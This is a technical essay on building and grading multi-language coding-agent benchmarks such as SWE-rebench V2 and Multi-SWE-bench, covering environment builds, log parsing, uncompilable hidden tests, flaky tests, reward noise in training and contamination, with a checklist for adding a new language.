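- A Cargo workspace is Rust's version of a monorepo. Cargo handles most of the work, but `cargo test` in the top folder sometimes tests only one package unless the agent adds `--workspace`. Some Rust packages also need a C library or a C++ compiler. One task in the dataset comes from `cxx`, which connects Rust to C++, and the developers' test changes include a C++ file.
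- A CMake project in C or C++ often expects libraries such as OpenSSL to be on the machine already, and CMake stops when it can't find one. The agent has to work out which system package contains the missing library, install it and run CMake again, perhaps several times. Then it may need to turn on an option that builds the tests, compile everything and find the test runner.

Standard install commands are often not enough to build a working environment. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Docker-Eval*, collected 334 issues from 40 repositories in nine languages to test how well agents build environments. They first tried a standard image and the usual install commands for each language, which produced an environment ready for testing in only 67 cases (20%).

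### Running the tests before and after the fix

Like SWE-bench, the SWE-rebench V2 pipeline validates tasks by running the tests without the gold patch and then with it. It always runs the full test suite. C and C++ programs have to be rebuilt after each patch, so the agent has to include a rebuild command in the recipes for those languages. If the duration library were written in C++ and not rebuilt, `parse_duration("1m30s")` would still return 60 after the gold patch, the new test would fail both times, and the pipeline would discard a valid task. Rust and Java tasks require less care because `cargo test` and `mvn test` recompile changed files automatically.

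Compiling also changes which tests count as fail-to-pass. If a new Rust test calls a function that only the gold patch introduces, the whole test program won't compile without the patch, so every test in it fails. This probably happened in the `cxx` task. Its pass-to-pass list is empty, and its fail-to-pass list includes general tests such as `test_c_return`, although the fix only added a way to append items to a list.

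The pipeline then keeps a task with a fail-to-pass test only if three models all judge its issue clear enough to work from. Finally, it repeats the tests three times and drops any task whose results change.

| Stage of SWE-rebench V2 | Pull requests | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from GitHub | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| Change at least one test | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Also have a linked issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
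| Come from a popular enough repository | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Have a working fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Have a clear issue | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Give the same results three times | 32,079 | 3,617 |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. Most of the early losses had nothing to do with building, since many pull requests had no tests or no linked issue. Installation mattered at the step that cut 583,809 candidates to 41,349, or 7%. Some of the rejected candidates came from repositories that installed properly but had no test that went from failing to passing, so the true build success rate is higher than 7%. The share of repositories that produced at least one working task is a better indicator. It was about 18%, compared with 31% for the team's earlier Python-only pipeline.

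Other groups have had similar trouble. *SWE-Compass* (2025) reports that only about 2% of its automated builds worked at first. Thirty experts then read the build logs and repaired what they could, which raised the share to about 8% and left about 4,000 working images.

Once a repository has a recipe, adding more tasks from it takes little work. Badertdinov and colleagues added more than 120,000 pull requests without linked issues from the repositories that worked, and a model wrote the task descriptions. They consider this set less reliable. When they checked 509 descriptions made the same way, 23% revealed some detail of the solution, though only 2.4% revealed the solution outright.

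### How many tasks each language keeps

Python has 21.6% of the 32,079 tasks (about 6,900) and Go has 20.6% (about 6,600), followed by JavaScript, TypeScript and Rust. For the other large languages, the table gives a minimum from a later project, *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), which ran agents on the SWE-rebench V2 tasks in nine languages. It reported how many tasks it used for each of four combinations of scaffold and model, and the table shows the largest count. The last column comes from Fu and colleagues' benchmark and averages ten models' success rates at building an environment and writing a test that fails before the gold patch and passes after it.

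| Language | Pull requests with tests and a linked issue | Tasks kept, at least | Tasks per 1,000 pull requests, at least | Setup success in Multi-Docker-Eval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 184,558 | 4,825 | 26 | 37.0 |
| Go | 123,424 | 4,827 | 39 | 54.5 |
| TypeScript | 114,164 | 3,714 | 33 | no tasks |
| JavaScript | 80,262 | 3,039 | 38 | 41.4 |
| Java | 75,114 | 1,366 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Rust | 49,703 | 2,388 | 48 | 15.9 |
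| C++ | 41,905 | 33 | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| PHP | 29,130 | 1,054 | 36 | 27.6 |
| C | 13,608 | 80 | 6 | 27.2 |

C++ started with more pull requests than PHP and ended with about a thirtieth as many tasks. The true task counts are somewhat higher, because Ahmad and colleagues used only tasks under the MIT, Apache and BSD licences and discarded runs that went wrong. Their counts for Python and Go are about 70% of the real totals. If the same share of C and C++ tasks is missing, SWE-rebench V2 has roughly 110 C tasks and 45 C++ tasks. The missing share may be larger for these languages, because Ahmad and colleagues dropped every run that reached its turn limit, and slow or confusing builds could make runs reach it more often. Even several times as many C and C++ tasks would be a small share of the 32,079 in SWE-rebench V2.

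Rust gave the most tasks per pull request in SWE-rebench V2 but has one of the lowest setup rates in Multi-Docker-Eval. I put little weight on the low rate, because 40 repositories across nine languages leaves only a handful in Rust, and some failures came from writing the test rather than building the project. Go is well ahead of Java and C++ on both measures. Fu and colleagues attribute Go's lead to its standard module system and single built-in test command. They attribute the failures in Java, Rust and C++ to system libraries, compilers and version requirements that are hard to infer. Some of the loss in C and C++ probably comes from the test logs, which vary so much between projects that the pipeline may fail to read them.

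### One attempt or ten

To choose their setup method, Badertdinov and colleagues compared a fixed pipeline with interactive agents on 103 tasks, each from a different repository, in ten languages. In the pipeline, a model read a set list of files, wrote installation commands and revised them from the error logs. The agents could explore the repository and run any command. The tasks came from SWE-bench, SWE-bench Multilingual and Multi-SWE-bench, where people had already written working installation commands. An attempt succeeded only if it led to exactly the same fail-to-pass tests as the manual setup.

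| Success within a number of attempts (%) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline, 480-billion-parameter model | 12.1 | 14.2 | 14.9 | 15.7 |
| Agent, 30-billion-parameter model | 17.4 | 30.5 | 36.9 | 46.1 |
| Agent, 480-billion-parameter model, longest context | 27.1 | 44.4 | 52.2 | 62.7 |

Being able to run commands mattered more than model size. The smaller model with a shell beat the larger model without one on the first attempt, and by the tenth attempt it had succeeded on almost three times as many tasks.

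Retrying helped a lot, but less than it would have if every repository were equally hard. With a 27.1% chance of success each time, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.271)^{10} \approx 0.96$$

The actual figure was 62.7%. Some repositories must therefore be easy for the agent and others nearly impossible, however often it tries. The common failures fit this explanation, since a retry can fix some of them but not all:

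- The agent picks the wrong version of the compiler or interpreter.
- A system library is missing.
- The agent installs from the wrong folder of a monorepo.
- The project needs a private package registry or a password.
- Different test runners print results in different formats.
- The agent stops too early, with a setup that looks right but is incomplete.

These percentages mostly reflect Python, which has 55 of the 103 tasks. C has five and C++ has two, so 62.7% is not a reliable estimate for C++ projects. The repositories are also easier than average in one respect, because people had already built all of them. That may be one reason the agent did better here than in the main run, which gave each repository a single attempt.

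### What a task costs

The setup agent averaged about 25 turns and 9 cents per repository, which comes to roughly $1,900 for all 21,692. The team then ran 583,809 container builds, averaging 2.71 minutes each, for a total of about 26,400 job-hours. The finished images take up 26.36 TiB. Dividing by the 32,079 kept tasks gives

$$\frac{\$1{,}900}{32{,}079} \approx \$0.06, \qquad \frac{26{,}400\ \text{hours}}{32{,}079} \approx 49\ \text{minutes}, \qquad \frac{26.36\ \text{TiB}}{32{,}079} \approx 0.84\ \text{GiB}$$

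Six cents is very little compared with the 200 hours that Pan and colleagues spent configuring 11 Python repositories by hand, but it covers only the setup agent, not the models that judged the issues. Failed builds took up most of the 49 minutes, because the pipeline ran about 18 builds for every task it kept. At an assumed price of 10 cents per job-hour, the builds would cost about $2,600, more than the agent. Ten setup attempts per repository would have cost around $19,000 in model calls.

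Some languages also need far more build time per kept task than the average suggests. Badertdinov and colleagues give one build time for all 20 languages, and Fu and colleagues break their costs down by model but not by language, but the number of failures allows a rough estimate. About 35,000 C++ candidates passed the popularity filter. At 2.71 minutes each, building them would take nearly 1,600 hours. Divided among 33 to 45 kept tasks, that is 35 to 48 hours per task, compared with about 43 minutes in Go. These figures are approximate because the published counts by language add up to somewhat more than 583,809, but that discrepancy is far too small to explain the gap between C++ and Go.

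A C++ build may take more or less than the average 2.71 minutes, because compiling a large project is slow but a build that can't find a library may stop within seconds. *EnvAgent* (2026), which builds environments for scientific software, notes that failed runs can end early and lower its average costs, so it reports successful runs separately. A C++ pipeline that succeeded more often could therefore have a higher average build time.

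Storage depends on how much the images have in common. Docker, the usual container software, builds images in layers, and images with the same lower layers can share them. According to the research group Epoch AI, the 850 Django images in SWE-bench are built on only 12 environment images. SWE-rebench V2 averages nine tasks per repository, so there are fewer opportunities for its images to share layers. Layers also save build time. *daVinci-Env* (2026) found that its Python builds often timed out while downloading Python or rebuilt layers that had not changed. It addressed this with ready-made images for Python 2.7 and 3.5 to 3.14, with the stable layers first. Ready-made images are harder to provide for C++, where projects need different system libraries as well as different compiler versions.

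Finished images also need some upkeep. By July 2026, three of the SWE-rebench V2 images had disappeared from Docker Hub, the public site that hosted them. Tests that download something as they run can also break, even if the image is still available.

### Comparing automated builders

SWE-Factory, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-Bench++ also automate setup. SWE-Factory divides the work among four agents. One explores the repository, one writes the container's build file, one writes the test script, and the last checks the results and has the others try again if something failed. The system also stores setups that worked for similar versions. RepoLaunch, the builder behind SWE-bench-Live, uses a single agent that picks a base image and runs commands in a container until it judges that the project works.

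Fu and colleagues tested both designs with the same ten models. SWE-Factory's builder succeeded on 30.6% of tasks on average, compared with 8.9% for RepoLaunch. RepoLaunch finished about four times faster but used three times as many input tokens. It also often marked a setup complete when the commands still needed correcting by hand. The comparison is a little unfair to RepoLaunch, because Fu and colleagues had to automate two steps that people did by hand in the original system. A newer version of RepoLaunch came out in 2026, so the 8.9% is weak evidence of how it performs now.

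SWE-Bench++ puts more effort into the steps after the build. It adds the names of required functions to vague task descriptions and drops tasks when an agent's failed attempt reveals a fault in the task. Fu and colleagues did not include it, so there is no setup rate to compare with the other two.

Failed container builds were the biggest problem in all these tests, at 36% of attempts with SWE-Factory's builder. Stronger models wrote better test scripts but failed at building almost as often, and models that reason at length before acting did slightly worse at building. However, all ten models date from 2025, and newer results are much better. *DockSmith* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to build Docker environments and used it to make over 30,000 of them in over 20 languages. These came from more than 15,000 repositories, about four times as many as in SWE-rebench V2. In November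 2026, *EnvAgent* produced working images in 66.7% to 90.7% of its runs, depending on the model, compared with 37.0% to 51.9% for older methods. These images only had to build and run, which is easier than reproducing a fixed bug.

*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), which turns developers' sessions with coding agents into tasks, has the highest rate. Of 338 candidates that passed an earlier check, 337 got through the environment stage. More than two thirds of them were in TypeScript or Go, and C and C++ were too rare to be reported separately. Building an ordinary TypeScript or Go project may now be close to solved, but there is no similar evidence for large C++ projects.

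### Easy builds survive

Discarding repositories that won't build saves money but changes what the remaining tasks measure. Kabir wrote the installation and test commands for SWE-bench Multilingual by hand and still lost about 30% of the repositories to failed or slow builds and slow tests. SWE-rebench V2 lost about 82% of its repositories at the execution stage.

Suppose a share *b* of a language's tasks can be built, and an agent would resolve a share *r*<sub>built</sub> of those and *r*<sub>lost</sub> of the others. The benchmark reports *r*<sub>built</sub>, which differs from the rate on all tasks by

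$$r_{\text{built}} - r_{\text{all}} = (1-b)\,(r_{\text{built}} - r_{\text{lost}})$$

Suppose an agent resolves 50% of the tasks that build and would resolve 30% of the others. In a language where 70% of tasks build, its true rate is 44%, so the benchmark overstates it by 6 points. In a language where only 10% build, its true rate is 32%, and the benchmark overstates it by 18 points. The agent would score 50% in both languages, so the benchmark would not show the real 12-point gap.

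Agents would probably do worse on the tasks that are lost because they won't build. Projects with complicated builds tend to be large, and the agent has to recompile them to test each idea. This is hard to confirm because a task that won't build can't be graded. SWE-Compass offers a possible way to check. Experts fixed the failed builds behind about three quarters of its final images, so comparing an agent's results on those tasks with its results on the rest would show whether projects that are hard to build also have harder bugs.

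The effect on which projects are included is easier to see. Of the 12 C++ tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, 11 come from the text-formatting library fmt and one from a JSON library. Both are small and need almost nothing else installed. Most of the benchmark's C tasks come from programs such as Redis, which includes most of its own dependencies and builds with one command. A high C++ score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would work on a browser or a game engine. Other rules also favor small, self-contained projects. Fu and colleagues accepted only repositories of up to 100 MB, and SWE-rebench V2 requires everything to run in one container, which rules out most systems that need a separate database or several services. The 120,000 extra pull requests don't widen the range of projects, because they come from the repositories that already worked.

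*Longtail-SWE* is designed to lose fewer tasks. It builds on the SWE-rebench V2 pipeline, but an agent sets up each task from its own commit instead of reusing one recipe for the whole repository. The pipeline also starts with the largest gold patches and repairs faulty tests and descriptions where it can. It still excludes tasks whose environments it can't get to work. Its 13 languages don't include C or C++.

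The filter has another drawback for training. The finished environments come with everything installed, so an agent that trains in them gets little practice with missing libraries or mismatched compilers, which are a larger part of the job in C++ than in Python. Training on setup may make up for some of this. *DockSmith* reports that adding records of agents building containers to a model's training data improved the model's results on SWE-bench and raised its scores by up to 3.37 points on tasks that involve a lot of command-line work, such as those in Terminal-Bench.

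## Grading patches reliably in each language

Once an environment builds, the test harness grades a patch using the log and exit code from the test run. Most Python projects share one test runner and have no compile step, so a harness written for Python can ignore many faults that can make it reject a correct patch in other languages. The agent then looks weaker in those languages than it is.

### Reading the log

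For a Go version of the duration library, the log contains lines like these:

```text
--- PASS: TestParseSeconds (0.00s)
--- FAIL: TestParseMixed (0.00s)
```

For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues had a model write a log parser for each repository from the log of a successful run, and rewrite it up to five times if it failed on other logs. The sample Go parser in the model's instructions stores each result under the test's name, without the package. If two packages each have a `TestParse`, the later result overwrites the earlier one, which can hide a failure. A sample parser for Elixir counts a test as passed if its name appears in the log and no failure message follows. Elixir's runner can print the name when the test starts, so a test that hangs until the harness stops the run may count as a pass.

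Structured reports avoid much of this guesswork. JUnit XML, a format from the Java world that runners in many languages can write, gives each test its own entry:

```xml
<testcase classname="DurationTest" name="parsesSeconds"/>
<testcase classname="DurationTest" name="parsesMixed">
  <failure message="expected 90 but was 60"/>
</testcase>
```

In Scala, the order and names of tests in the free-text log can change from run to run, so a parser may not recognize the same test before and after the fix. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore use XML reports wherever the runner supports them. *Multi-SWE-bench* describes similar problems in Java, where parallel threads sometimes mixed their output in ways that no rule could separate. Some test names contained timestamps or random suffixes, and ByteDance excluded those tasks. Other names changed from lower to upper case between runs, so the team converted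 them all to lower case.

XML test reports stay on disk after a run. If the next patch doesn't compile, the runner writes no new reports, and a test harness that prints every XML file it finds will include passes from an earlier run. The harness should delete old reports before each run.

C++ projects use several test runners, which count tests differently. GoogleTest prints a line for each test case. Catch2 normally prints details only for failures, plus a total. CTest, which comes with CMake, often treats a whole test program as one test. If that program already contains a broken case, CTest reports a failure both before and after the fix, so a new test inside the program can't appear on the fail-to-pass list.

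In C and C++, stale binaries (programs left over from an earlier build) can make correct patches fail and wrong patches pass. If the stale binary was built with the gold patch, every later patch passes, even an empty one. Cleaning and recompiling before each run prevents both errors, as long as the script stops when compilation fails.

### Exit codes as an alternative

*SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) grades patches by the test runner's exit code instead of using log parsers. Most test runners exit with code 0 if every test passed and with another number if not. A script prints this code on a marked line, and the test harness reads only that line. After setting aside nine runs that gave no valid code, Guo and colleagues checked 2,085 logs from Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript projects by hand, and the exit code matched their reading every time. They did not test Go, Rust,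 C or C++.

An exit code summarizes a test run accurately, but it isn't enough to grade a patch. One code covers the whole run, so a test that was already broken keeps it nonzero even after a correct fix. The run also has to include the hidden tests. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) describes an earlier setup that graded by exit code without adding them. That setup counted an empty patch as resolved on four of six issues, while official grading counted none. The missing tests caused the error, so grading with a log parser would have produced the same error.

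Shell scripts can also lose the tests' exit code. If a script pipes test output through `tail` to shorten it, the shell normally returns the exit code of `tail` instead of the tests'. The `pipefail` option fixes this.

Exit codes and log parsers are most useful together. If the exit code indicates a failure and the parser finds none, the parser has probably missed something. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) has a model interpret the raw logs instead of relying on fixed rules. That might help with jumbled Java output, but the model can also misread a log.

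### When a hidden test does not compile

Suppose a new issue asks for a way to turn 90 seconds back into "1m30s" but doesn't name the function. The Python developers called it `format_duration`, and the Go developers called it `Format`. The agent writes a correct function in each language but names it `to_text` in Python and `ToText` in Go. The hidden tests in Python are:

```python
import duration
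import pytest

def test_seconds():
    assert duration.parse_duration("90s") == 90

def test_rejects_words():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        duration.parse_duration("soon")

def test_format():
    assert duration.format_duration(90) == "1m30s"
```

Python looks up `format_duration` only when `test_format` runs, so the other two tests are unaffected. The Go tests look much the same:

```go
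package duration

import "testing"

func TestSeconds(t *testing.T) {
	if got, _ := Parse("90s"); got != 90 {
		t.Fatal(got)
	}
}

func TestRejectsWords(t *testing.T) {
	if _, err := Parse("soon"); err == nil {
		t.Fatal("expected an error")
	}
}

func TestFormat(t *testing.T) {
	if got := Format(90); got != "1m30s" {
		t.Fatal(got)
	}
}
```

Go compiles all the tests in a package into one program. If the function `Format` is missing, the compiler stops with `undefined: Format`, and none of the three tests runs.

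| Test | Python, before the fix | Python, agent's patch | Go, before the fix | Go, agent's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse "90s" | pass | pass | no result | no result |
| Reject "soon" | pass | pass | no result | no result |
| Format 90 | fail | fail | no result | no result |

All three tests pass with the gold patch in both languages. Python therefore has one fail-to-pass test and two pass-to-pass tests. If the test harness counts missing results as failures, Go has three fail-to-pass tests and no pass-to-pass tests.

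The agent's correct patch fails in both languages because one failed test is enough, but the fault does more damage in Go. With partial credit, the patch would score two thirds in Python and zero in Go. The benchmark's makers could keep the Python task by dropping `test_format` from the list, but in Go they would have to edit the test file so that it compiles. The usual validation is also weaker in Go, because even a useless new test gets onto the fail-to-pass list if it mentions `Format`.

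Even if the agent guesses the function's name, its signature may not match the tests. If the agent's `Format` returned an error value as well as the text, the Go tests still wouldn't compile. In Java, a test won't compile if it calls a method that declares a checked exception and doesn't handle it. Maven usually compiles all the tests in a module together, so one such error can stop all of them from running.

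In Python, a missing name imported at the top of a test file can stop every test in the file from running. In Guo and colleagues' example from the `attrs` library, the hidden tests import a new function called `to_bool`. An agent that named it `to_boolean` would cause an import error, and none of the 21 tests would run. Exit codes don't distinguish this from an ordinary test failure. Guo and colleagues found that 60 of the 778 tasks their exit-code check accepted had tests that could not run at all before the fix, and they recommend removing such tasks.

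*Multi-SWE-bench* suggests how much more common the problem is in some languages. ByteDance records separately whether a test failed before the fix or gave no result. Averaging its figures over all tasks in each language gives:

| Language | Tests per task that failed before the fix | Tests per task with no result before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 3 | 0 |
| JavaScript | 5 | 1 |
| Go | 3 | 31 |
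| C++ | 0.1 | 29 |
| Java | 48 | 124 |
| C | 1 | 250 |
| Rust | 2 | 283 |
| TypeScript | 3 | 650 |

All of these tests pass after the fix. One bug fix rarely changes the behavior of 283 tests, so failed builds are the likely reason for most of the missing results in Rust, C and C++. ByteDance confirms that some projects didn't compile before the fix because the new tests used functions or variables that only the gold patch defined. A few projects dominate the averages, and nearly all the missing TypeScript results come from one project, Material UI. Python's count is zero partly because SWE-bench counts a missing test as failed and runs only the relevant test files.

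Removing every such task would eliminate far more tasks in Rust or C than in Python. SWE-rebench V2 keeps them and adds a generated description of the name, inputs and outputs of each function that the tests call. *Longtail-SWE* requires the tests to compile and run both before and after the fix, and has an agent repair them if they don't. On the same 1,096 candidates, this agent produced 539 working tasks, compared with 377 for the SWE-rebench V2 setup agent. This agent and a wider pool of candidates together raised the number of working tasks from 6 to 86 in Kotlin, from 2 to 78 in Scala and from 9 to 54 in Swift. According to the logs, part of the gain came from test files that had not compiled before the fix.

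### Rust tests inside the source file

Rust developers often put unit tests at the bottom of the file that contains the code:

```rust
pub fn parse_duration(text: &str) -> Option<u64> {
    // the code to fix
}

#[cfg(test)]
mod tests {
    use super::*;

    #[test]
    fn adds_units() {
        assert_eq!(parse_duration("1m30s"), Some(90));
    }
}
```

SWE-rebench V2 separates tests from the fix by file path, counting changes as tests if the path contains "test" or "e2e". A change to `src/duration.rs` therefore goes entirely into the gold patch, including the new test `adds_units`. If the test harness then counts missing tests as failures, `adds_units` joins the fail-to-pass list. An agent can pass it only by happening to write a test with the same name, because the hidden test files don't include it. Copying in the developers' version of the whole file would add the test but also overwrite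 the agent's fix with the developers' own.

The path rule can also misclassify source files as tests. The published pattern has no word boundaries, so it matches `latest.rs`. If the real fix changes such a file, the test harness would apply that part of the fix along with the tests.

Badertdinov and colleagues flag tasks with such inline tests, while *Longtail-SWE*, which doesn't cover Rust, rejects them. Rejecting these tasks is simple but would discard a lot of ordinary Rust unit testing. Copying only the test module into the agent's version of the file is probably better. The code still won't compile if those tests call a private helper that the agent didn't write, so someone also has to check for that.

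### Flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. The three repeated runs in SWE-rebench V2 reduced 33,049 tasks to 32,079, a loss of 2.9%. The true share of flaky tasks is probably higher. If a test fails at random with probability *p*, it gives the same result three times with probability

$$(1-p)^3 + p^3$$

Three independent runs of a flaky test all give the same result 25% of the time if the test fails half the time, but 73% of the time if it fails one time in ten. Catching a one-in-ten failure with 95% probability takes 29 runs, which is impractical for every task in a large training set but feasible for a benchmark of a few hundred.

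Some of the randomness comes from how the tests run. ByteDance traced unstable Java and C results to too many threads running at once and reduced the parallelism.

### Labels for clean and confounded tasks

Repeated runs don't find a test that wrongly rejects a correct patch every time. SWE-rebench V2 therefore has a model read each task's issue, tests and gold patch and assign a label:

| Label | Meaning |
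|---|---|
| A | The issue is clear and the tests match it |
| B1 | A correct fix may fail because of unrelated tests |
| B2 | The tests expect names or signatures that the issue doesn't mention |
| B3 | Essential information is available only through a link |
| B4 | The issue doesn't make the expected behavior clear |
| B5 | The gold patch includes unrelated changes that the tests may require |
| B6 | The task needs specialist knowledge that is in neither the issue nor the repository |
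| B7 | The gold patch contains inline tests |

Label A marks clean tasks, and the B labels mark confounded ones, where a failure may have little to do with the agent's ability. To test the labels, Badertdinov and colleagues sampled 60 clean and confounded tasks with a similar mix of languages and patch sizes. With three attempts per task, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the clean tasks and 4% of the confounded ones. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28% and 8%, and the other three models showed similar gaps.

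Even if each group had only 30 tasks, the standard error of Gemini's 30-point gap would be about 9 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The labels do identify tasks that agents fail more often, but they don't prove that the tests rejected correct patches, because a vague issue can also lead an agent to write a wrong patch.

Missing names are by far the most common repairable fault in less widely used languages. The labelling model assigned B2, the label for missing names, to 1,408 (43%) of the 3,261 candidates for *Longtail-SWE*, and B5 to 136. Only 1,096 candidates were clean.

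### Audits of wrong verdicts

*Multi-SWE-bench* provides the best human evidence on test quality by language. Its annotators rated the tests for nearly all candidate tasks, and ByteDance dropped tasks with low ratings. The share with low ratings was 39% in JavaScript, 34% in C, 28% in TypeScript, 25% in Go, 22% in Rust, 17% in C++ and 10% in Java. These rates depend on the chosen projects as well as the languages. Because ByteDance removed those tasks, they are not error rates for the benchmark's published scores. But faulty tests are probably common in Multi-SWE-RL, a training set of 4,723 tasks that ByteDance otherwise built by the same process, because it skipped this review.

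*Longtail-SWE* used a model to check 364 tasks that had come through the SWE-rebench V2 process in 13 less common languages. The model flagged 82% for tests that required undocumented functions or exact outputs, and 89% for tests that missed part of the required behavior. Those rates are probably somewhat high, because in a separate check against human judgments, the full panel of three models caught 49 of 51 faulty tasks but also rejected 7 of 14 sound ones. The two human annotators also found the job hard, and initially agreed little more than chance would predict.

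*Longtail-SWE* repaired the tests for 63 tasks without changing the issues, and ran the same Claude Opus 5.5 patches against both versions of the tests. The pass rate rose from 29.1% with the original tests to 67.2% with the repaired ones. Most benchmarks would not gain 38 points, because this sample contains only tasks that needed repair, but the result shows that faulty tests can reject more than half of an agent's correct patches.

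One of those tasks, from an Erlang project, required a setting to accept a second kind of text value. All three Opus patches did this, but the original tests rejected them because the program didn't also convert the old kind into the new one, which the issue never required. In a Haskell task, the original tests instead passed an incomplete patch. The issue required removing certain code throughout the project, but the patch left five instances in places the tests didn't check.

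For SWE-bench Pro, which covers four languages, OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

### Faults in the scaffold

The scaffold can also corrupt a correct fix before it reaches the test harness. OpenHands collected the agent's patch from the output of its command tool, which replaced tabs with spaces. A patch includes unchanged lines that must match the file exactly, so `git apply` rejected the patch if the file used tabs. The standard Go formatter indents with tabs, while most Python code uses spaces, so the fault was easy to miss on Python benchmarks. ByteDance fixed it in MopenHands by saving the patch to a file and reading it from there.

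The test harness correctly rejected those patches because they no longer applied. In C and C++, compiled files can also prevent a patch from applying if they end up in it, so ByteDance made the adapted scaffolds ignore those files.

Researchers can tell the two kinds of fault apart by grading the gold patch directly, then making the same edits inside the scaffold and submitting them as usual. If only the directly graded patch passes, the fault is in the scaffold.

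Scaffolds also affect scores in ways this test won't detect. Ahmad and colleagues ran one model on SWE-bench Multilingual and got 57.1% with MSWE-agent but 48.4% with MopenHands, where the model got stuck in loops on 5–10% of tasks.

### What wrong verdicts do to the reward

In training, the verdict becomes the reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the errors with two rates. Suppose a correct patch fails with probability β, a wrong patch passes with probability α, and a share *q* of the agent's patches is correct. The average reward is

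$$q(1-\beta) + (1-q)\alpha = \alpha + q(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

If β is 0.3 and α is 0.2, an improvement in *q* raises the reward by only half as much as it should. If the two rates add up to more than 1, the reward falls as the agent improves.

Real grading errors are often less random than this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that wrong passes recur on the same tasks, so more attempts don't average them out. Missing names are just as persistent. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares several attempts at the same task. In its usual form, attempt *i* with reward *r*<sub>i</sub> gets the score

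$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. Suppose the agent writes eight correct Go patches for the formatting task:

- If none of them uses the name `Format`, every reward is 0. The attempts don't differ, so the model learns nothing from the task.
- If one of them happens to use it, that attempt scores +2.65 and the other seven score −0.38 each. The model learns to guess the name.
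- If all eight use it but a flaky test fails one of them, that attempt scores −2.65. The model learns to avoid a correct solution.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often tests for Python tasks reject correct fixes. They had two models check the tests in SWE-Gym, and counted a test as faulty only if it actually rejected a reasonable alternative fix. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a faulty test. In a training sample, the share was 74% among tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, and 20% among those it sometimes solved. For one task, adding one missing sentence to the issue raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

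They then trained the model on either 512 original tasks or 512 checked tasks of similar difficulty, with three runs for each set. Training on the checked tasks led to scores 2.4 points higher on most of SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Replacing only the never-solved tasks gave no such gain on average. Those tasks rarely affect GRPO, while faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves supplied about a fifth of the useful comparisons.

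About a quarter of the patches that passed were wrong. Adding tests that caught a quarter of these wrong patches did not clearly change the final scores, but the benchmarks' own tests may accept the same kinds of errors.

No comparable experiment exists for Rust, Java or C++. If tests in those languages reject more correct patches than Python tests do, a model trained on all four languages would learn less from each task in those three. Disappointing results from Rust training could then be due to poor tests, even if practice in Rust is useful.

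### Checklist for a new language

1. Grade the gold patch and an empty patch on every task. The gold patch should always pass and the empty one should always fail.
2. Submit a patch that doesn't compile. The test harness should report a build failure and no passing tests. If any test passes, look for stale binaries or old XML reports.
3. Remove the code that a task's tests are supposed to check, and confirm that they fail. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* uses this check to grade tests that agents write in Go, Python, C and TypeScript.
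4. Compare the number of parsed results with the runner's own total, and compare the parsed failures with the exit code.
5. Store each test under its full name, including the package or module, and look for duplicates and for names that change between runs.
6. Try to compile the hidden tests on the unfixed code. If they need a name that the issue doesn't mention, add it to the task description or edit the tests.
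7. Look for tests inside source files, and for source files that the path rule mistakes for tests.
8. Repeat the tests with the gold patch, using the same number of threads as in the real evaluation. Use about 30 runs if a one-in-ten failure would matter.
9. Submit some gold patches through each scaffold, including changes to files that use tabs.
10. Read a sample of failed patches from the strongest available agent in each language. Keep all patches so that they can be regraded after a repair. The *Longtail-SWE* team did this with 5,688 stored attempts, fixed faults in patch application and log parsing, and removed 35 of its 237 tasks.

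## Checking whether memorization inflates Python scores

Contamination makes an agent look stronger than it is, the opposite effect of faulty tests. The Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 famous projects, and most of their fixes date from before 2023, so nearly every current model could have been trained on them. A model may reproduce a Django fix from memory but have to work out a similar fix in a lesser-known Rust project, and the resulting gap in scores would look like a difference in ability.

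Suppose a model recalls something useful about a share *c* of the tasks in a language, and this raises its resolution rate on those tasks by *d* points. Its score in that language is then *cd* points too high, and the gap between Python and language *L* is too wide by

$$c_{\text{Py}}\,d_{\text{Py}} - c_L\,d_L$$

Memorization widens the gap between a model's Python and Rust scores only if it raises the Python score more, so showing that models remember Python tasks isn't enough. Suppose a model recalls 30% of the Python tasks and gains 25 points on them, which makes its overall Python score 7.5 points too high. If it recalls 10% of the Rust tasks with the same benefit, its Rust score is 2.5 points too high, and memorization accounts for 5 points of the gap.

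| If memory inflates Python scores | Test | What else could give the same result |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows details of the fix that it hasn't been shown | Ask for the file or the patch without giving access to the code | The issue gives the answer away, or the answer is easy to guess |
| It does better on old tasks than on new ones | Compare tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date of its latest training data | The new tasks are harder |
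| It does worse when the code looks unfamiliar, but only on old tasks | Rename and rearrange the code | The new names are less informative |
| Its score falls without the tasks it may have seen | Remove tasks by date or by signs of copying | The removed tasks were easier |
| All these effects are larger in Python | Run the same test in several languages | The benchmarks differ in other ways |

Only the last prediction concerns the language gap directly, and few researchers have tested it.

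### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

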